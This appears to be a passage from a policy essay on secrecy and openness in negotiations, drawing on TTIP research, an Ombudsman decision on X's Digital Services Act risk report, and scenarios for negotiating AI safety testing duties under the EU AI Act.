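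One closed forum, the advisory group the Commission set up on TTIP, worked better than the Code's provider workshops. It had equal numbers of business and non-business members. For *The Promise of Transparency*, Young and Chafiz (2019) interviewed 43 people who had followed or tried to influence the talks, and heard that even group members with serious reservations about the agreement had worked to improve its text.

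The effect on trust is harder to judge. Heldt (2019), in *Contested EU trade governance*, argues that partial openness made the protests worse because each release reminded people that other texts were still secret. In March 2015, 375 organisations demanded full publication, and about 200,000 people demonstrated in Berlin that autumn. But campaigners had been organising against TTIP since before the Commission published its proposals, and nobody can know how large the protests would have been without the releases. *Lack of Trust, Campaigning and Opposition against the TTIP*, which uses an EU opinion survey, links low support for the agreement to distrust of the Commission and big companies, and to intense campaigning in some countries. Publishing legal texts would do little to reduce any of these.

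Secrecy itself probably reduces support. In a 2017 survey experiment in Germany, 2,575 people rated the same imaginary agreement between the EU and Australia. People who read that the talks had been secret until the end were about 20 percentage points less likely to rate it positively than people who read that every proposal had gone online immediately. The experiment didn't include half-open talks like TTIP, so both findings could be right. Openness from the start may earn trust that negotiators can't recover by opening up halfway through, after months of accusations. A business representative told Young and Chafiz that the missing American text had "opened the door for people to say just anything", since nobody could disprove it.

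Some officials told Heldt that publication had strengthened the EU's bargaining position, because the Americans could see that its positions were genuine and American groups that liked them could lobby their own government. The United States made no greater concessions as a result. Publication also left the Commission less room to manoeuvre, which benefited people who wanted a different text. Germany's economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, complained publicly about the Commission's concessions, and the Commission rewrote its proposal on investor disputes to win over German Social Democrats in the European Parliament.

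Heldt concludes that partial transparency led the negotiations to fail, but the evidence is weak. The interviews took place in January 2016, eight months before the talks stalled, so the officials couldn't have been explaining the failure. They also mentioned another cause, that the United States cared more about a Pacific trade deal. The Commission evidently didn't consider publication a disaster, because it later used the same measures in its other trade talks.

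Heldt's most worrying finding is that officials moved their discussions to meetings and phone calls to avoid creating emails that they might have to release. Coremans, in *Opening up by Closing off*, found that informal briefings between the Commission and the European Parliament multiplied because officials had too many documents to prepare and members had too many to read. Coremans asked specifically about evasion and found none. The two accounts are compatible because Heldt's concerns officials who had concessions to hide while bargaining with the other side, whereas Coremans studied two EU institutions keeping each other informed. Heldt's account is the better guide to trilogues, since they involve bargaining.

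### What secrecy protects in a safety rule

The Commission published its regulatory proposals in the TTIP negotiations and withheld its tariff offers because it thought only the tariffs involved trade-offs. Negotiators on AI rules could also ask, for each provision, what secrecy protects and for how long.

| Part of a safety rule | What secrecy protects | For how long | What negotiators could publish during the talks |
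|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback positions on thresholds, deadlines and fines | Bargaining strength | Until the deal is final | Opening positions, and offers the other side has seen |
| Definitions and exceptions | Little, once both sides have seen them | Until then | The wording |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Test questions and methods | Possibly years | The duty to test, who does it and what follows from a bad result |
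| Model security | Details of a company's defences | As long as the company uses them | The kinds of attacker that the defences must stop |
| Company risk reports | Trade secrets and some security details | Varies by passage | What companies must publish and what they may remove |

Suppose Parliament wants safety duties to start at 10^24 operations of training compute and the Council wants 10^26, but the governments would privately settle for 10^25. If Parliament learns this, it has no reason to accept anything higher. Once 10^25 is in the law, knowing the governments' fallback position is of almost no use. The Council's paper 8689/26, which set out fallback options for the AI Act amendments, likewise lost most of its value when the negotiators reached their deal a week later.

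Tests for dangerous capabilities check, for example, whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Publishing the questions could help an attacker, and a developer could train a model to do well on them, which would make the results meaningless. These risks remain after negotiations end, so a regulator has good reason to keep some of its files secret. But negotiators rarely need to see the questions, because a law can require the test without including them. The Code of Practice likewise describes the attackers that a company's security must withstand without describing any company's defences. Protecting such details is therefore a poor reason to keep a draft law secret.

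The case for keeping definitions and exceptions secret is weaker once both sides have seen them. An error in a definition can exclude the incidents that a regulator most needs to know about, and people outside the negotiations may be the only ones who notice.

### The decision on X's risk report

Company risk reports are harder to sort because they mix sensitive and harmless passages. In September 2023, the social media platform X sent the Commission its first annual risk report under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. The law requires the largest platforms to assess risks such as the spread of illegal content and to undergo an independent audit. They must publish their risk reports within three months of receiving the audit report, but may remove sensitive information.

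Two weeks after the Commission received X's report, a journalist asked for a copy. The Commission refused, first to protect X's commercial interests and later also to protect an investigation into X that it opened that December. It relied on a general presumption that such reports should not be disclosed, so it didn't check which passages were sensitive. X later published a redacted version, and the journalist objected to the redactions.

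The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (7 May 2026) found maladministration. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, had recommended in November 2025 that the Commission review the report and release as much of it as possible, but the Commission declined.

The Commission argued that releasing the report itself would take away X's right to remove confidential passages. If it consulted X and got no reply, officials would have to judge highly sensitive material themselves and might face a legal challenge. Anjinho answered that the access rules require officials to make their own judgment even when a company does reply, and that if a possible lack of reply justified refusing, nobody could obtain a document written by an outside party.

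The Commission also feared that disclosure would harm its dialogue with the platforms. Anjinho thought this unlikely, because the platforms have a legal duty to cooperate and the Commission can fine them. She also did not accept the Commission's view that people who want to check a platform's compliance are pursuing a private interest. She pointed to harms such as identity theft and sexual violence, and to how fast new AI tools are developing. Companies may still withhold information that can "reasonably be regarded as sensitive".

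Anjinho's decision isn't binding, and it came more than two and a half years after the request. It would also help less with a request for an AI company's model report, because her reasoning starts from the Digital Services Act's requirement that platforms publish their reports. The Code of Practice's duty to publish became weaker with every draft, and it now requires companies to publish a summary at most. Those changes probably also weakened the case for anyone who later asks the Commission for the full report.

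### One testing duty negotiated in three ways

Suppose that Parliament wants outside experts to test the most capable models before release, while the Council wants companies to test their own. Both have published their positions. The negotiators will meet three times, four weeks apart, and Parliament will vote six weeks after the deal. At the second meeting, the Council offers to accept outside testing, with an exception for companies that have "equivalent internal expertise". An AI company suggested this phrase to one of the Council's member governments.

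**Full secrecy.** The company hears about the offer within days. It presses friendly governments to keep the exception and sends the rapporteur a paper on the shortage of qualified testers. Safety charities are still campaigning for the principle of outside testing, which the Council has already conceded. Testing organisations know how many models they could handle and would earn money from the duty, but they are unaware that anyone is discussing their capacity. At the third meeting, the rapporteur accepts the exception in exchange for stricter incident reporting. The charities find the phrase after the deal, when they can only ask Parliament to amend or reject the whole text.

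**Live publication.** Everyone can read the offer on the evening of the second meeting. By the next morning, the charities are urging Parliament to strike out the exception, and the testing organisations are disputing that there are too few of them. Companies that dislike outside testing now know which governments to lobby, and press them to withdraw the offer. The rapporteur has publicly promised to refuse the exception, and so finds it hard to accept it in return for a concession. The duty may end up stronger, or the talks may fail. The negotiators may also discuss the offer by phone and leave the fourth column empty until the third meeting, in which case the charities are no better off than under secrecy.

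If the talks are private but contacts are logged and reasons published, nobody outside sees the offer. The negotiators and the governments they represent must still publish each submission within a week, so the company's paper with the phrase "equivalent internal expertise" appears online before the third meeting. The charities and testing organisations can answer it, though they don't know whether any government likes the idea. The rapporteur reads their replies and could still make the trade, perhaps with a narrower exception. After the deal, the negotiators explain why outside testing has an exception and what they got for it. Members of Parliament then have six weeks to compare that explanation with the submissions.

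Logging would have shown who proposed dropping the outside auditors from the real AI Act in late 2023, a question its drafts leave open. But it works only if the national governments keep logs too. Otherwise the company can make its suggestion to officials in a national capital, and it won't appear in the Brussels log.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much openness would have to reduce the exception's chances to be worthwhile. Suppose outside testing is worth 10 units to the public without the exception and 4 with it, and no deal is worth 0. Under secrecy, the chance of a deal is 90% and the exception gets into 60% of deals, so the average result is 0.9 × (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4) = 5.76. If live publication cuts the chance of a deal to 70%, it must also cut the exception's chance to just under 30% to match that result. If logging cuts the chance of a deal only to 85%, it needs to cut the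 exception's chance only to about 54%. Nobody has measured any of these effects in a trilogue. The evidence suggests that an audience for the bargaining prevents more deals than a list of requests would, so logging could be worthwhile with a much smaller effect on the exception.

### Talks that move to corridors, and pressure against the duties

Any rule that makes officials record or publish their dealings gives them a reason to deal elsewhere, as some did in TTIP. In a trilogue, if the rapporteur and the Presidency start settling points by phone because the formal talks are public, the shadow rapporteurs and smaller governments could lose sight of the bargaining along with the public. Published reasons are the hardest of the six forms to evade. The mandates and the final law are public, so anyone can see that a duty has shrunk and ask for an explanation, wherever the negotiators agreed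 to the change.

Openness also helps people who want weaker duties. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces California's AB 2013, a bill requiring developers to disclose their training data. Opponents objected that its definitions were vague, that compliance might not be feasible and that it protected trade secrets poorly. Legislators then exempted some systems, such as those that operate aircraft, and let developers give the size of their data in general ranges. After further objections, they limited the bill to generative AI and to a system's original developer. The final law requires only very high-level disclosure.

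Some of these changes may have been improvements, since a duty that covers every "artificial intelligence system or service" is hard to apply. The companies might have won as much or more in private. But the bill went through the legislature in public and still lost detail at each stage.

The effect of publicity on safety also depends on what happens if talks fail. TTIP's opponents were defending existing rules, which stayed in place when the talks stalled. When negotiators are creating a safety duty, as in the AI Act trilogues of 2023, failure leaves companies without one. Publicity that makes agreement harder then works against safety, even if most of the people who use it want stricter rules. In 2026, the negotiators were mostly delaying or loosening duties, and without a deal the high-risk rules would have applied from August. A safety campaigner could therefore reasonably have accepted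 secret talks in 2023 and demanded open ones in 2026, and a company that wanted lighter rules could have done the reverse.
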